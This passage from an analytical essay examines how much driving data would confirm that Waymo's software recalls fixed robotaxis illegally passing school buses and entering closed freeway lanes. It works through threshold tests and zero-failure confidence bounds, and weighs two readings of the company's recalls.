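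A fleet that just meets the claim would average 0.8 illegal passes in four weeks. If the threshold were three passes, that fleet would reach it by chance in about 5% of four-week periods. If a new release raised the rate to 1 per 1,000, the fleet would average eight passes in four weeks and reach the threshold 99% of the time, usually within the first two weeks.

When the threshold is reached, the developer should carry out a response it chose in advance. For example, it could keep the cars away from school routes at pick-up and drop-off times until engineers find the cause. Austin's school district asked Waymo for something similar in November 2025, and says the company refused. The engineers would also have to re-examine the safety argument. If it was based on the assumption that a change to the prediction software leaves older rules unaffected, they would have to withdraw that assumption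 and look for other rules the change might have disturbed.

### How many encounters confirm a remedy?

Detecting a fault takes far less data than showing that it is gone. The zero-failure bound from the section on test driving applies here, with encounters in place of miles. The table gives the number of failure-free encounters needed for 95% confidence that the failure rate is below a given limit.

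| Limit, illegal passes per 1,000 encounters | With no passes | With one pass | With two passes | Time with no passes, at 2,000 a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 | 1.5 weeks |
| 0.1 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 | 15 weeks |
| 0.01 | 300,000 | 474,000 | 630,000 | 150 weeks |

Even a good remedy can fail a strict test. If it cut the true rate to 0.05 passes per 1,000 encounters, half the limit in the claim, the fleet would have only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a pass. A developer should therefore plan for the longer tests that allow one or two passes, and set the rules before it knows the results.

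At this pace, the fleet would have met about 6,600 school buses between 17 November 2025, when every car had the update, and 10 December, when Waymo filed the recall. Even if no car had passed one illegally, that would show only that the rate of illegal passing was below about 0.46 per 1,000 buses, roughly half the earlier rate suggested by the citations. Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers may have rested on other evidence, such as simulation. Its Safety Board looked at how often people pass school buses illegally, but the filing includes neither that rate nor Waymo's own.

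The statement that there have been no citations since March is stronger evidence. Excluding the summer holidays, it covers about 20 school weeks, or 40,000 encounters under the same assumption. If there were no illegal passes in that time, the rate is below 0.075 per 1,000 with 95% confidence, which would meet the claim. If only half of illegal passes lead to a citation, the upper limit doubles to 0.15, slightly too high to support the claim. Because the company kept improving the software, this would be evidence for the cars as they drove in 2026, not for the remedy it had declared complete the previous November.

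For closed lanes, the sensible unit to count is the closure, because several of the seven cars on 18 May may have met the same row of cones. If they did, their encounters were no more independent of one another than those of the cars in the San Francisco blackout. To show that its fleet enters fewer than one closure in 100, Waymo would need its cars to meet about 300 separate closures without entering any. It could gather this evidence with specialists aboard before it lets empty cars or passengers back on the freeway.

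Engineers can also test new software by replaying recordings of the earlier incidents. The old software should repeat its mistake in the replay; otherwise, the replay can't show whether the new version fixed it. But passing every replay shows only that the new version can handle closures Waymo already knew about.

### Two readings of the recalls

Waymo calls the November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. There is a good case for this description. The company found the first bus event without waiting for a complaint, traced the cause within weeks and updated the whole fleet in less than two weeks. It took its cars off freeways in April and again in May before any regulator ordered it to. No child or road worker was hurt in the incidents behind the two cases. Waymo's cars also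 have one advantage over human drivers, such as the five who passed the bus in Austin, because a software update can correct the whole fleet's behaviour.

The opposite reading is that Waymo released software, and then remedies, before it had enough evidence. Stopped school buses and rows of cones are common. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, so a release that made them drive past a stop arm failed at an ordinary part of city driving. Reports of illegal passes continued after the bus remedy, and cars kept entering closed lanes after the freeway remedy. In both cases the public learned from school districts and government agencies that the problem had returned, while schoolchildren and road crews bore the risk.

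The first reading fits how Waymo detects and responds to faults, but the second is more convincing as an account of how it decided the faults were gone, especially on freeways. Waymo returned to freeways 17 days after deciding on a recall, and its filing contains no count of closures that the updated cars had handled correctly. The company may have had such a count and kept it private, but if so, it wasn't enough to predict what happened in the autumn.

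California now requires Waymo to demonstrate "effective corrective actions" before the ban ends. The DMV has not said publicly how many closures, or what failure rate, would satisfy it. Setting those thresholds before Waymo presents its results would make it much harder for either side to settle for whatever evidence is available.
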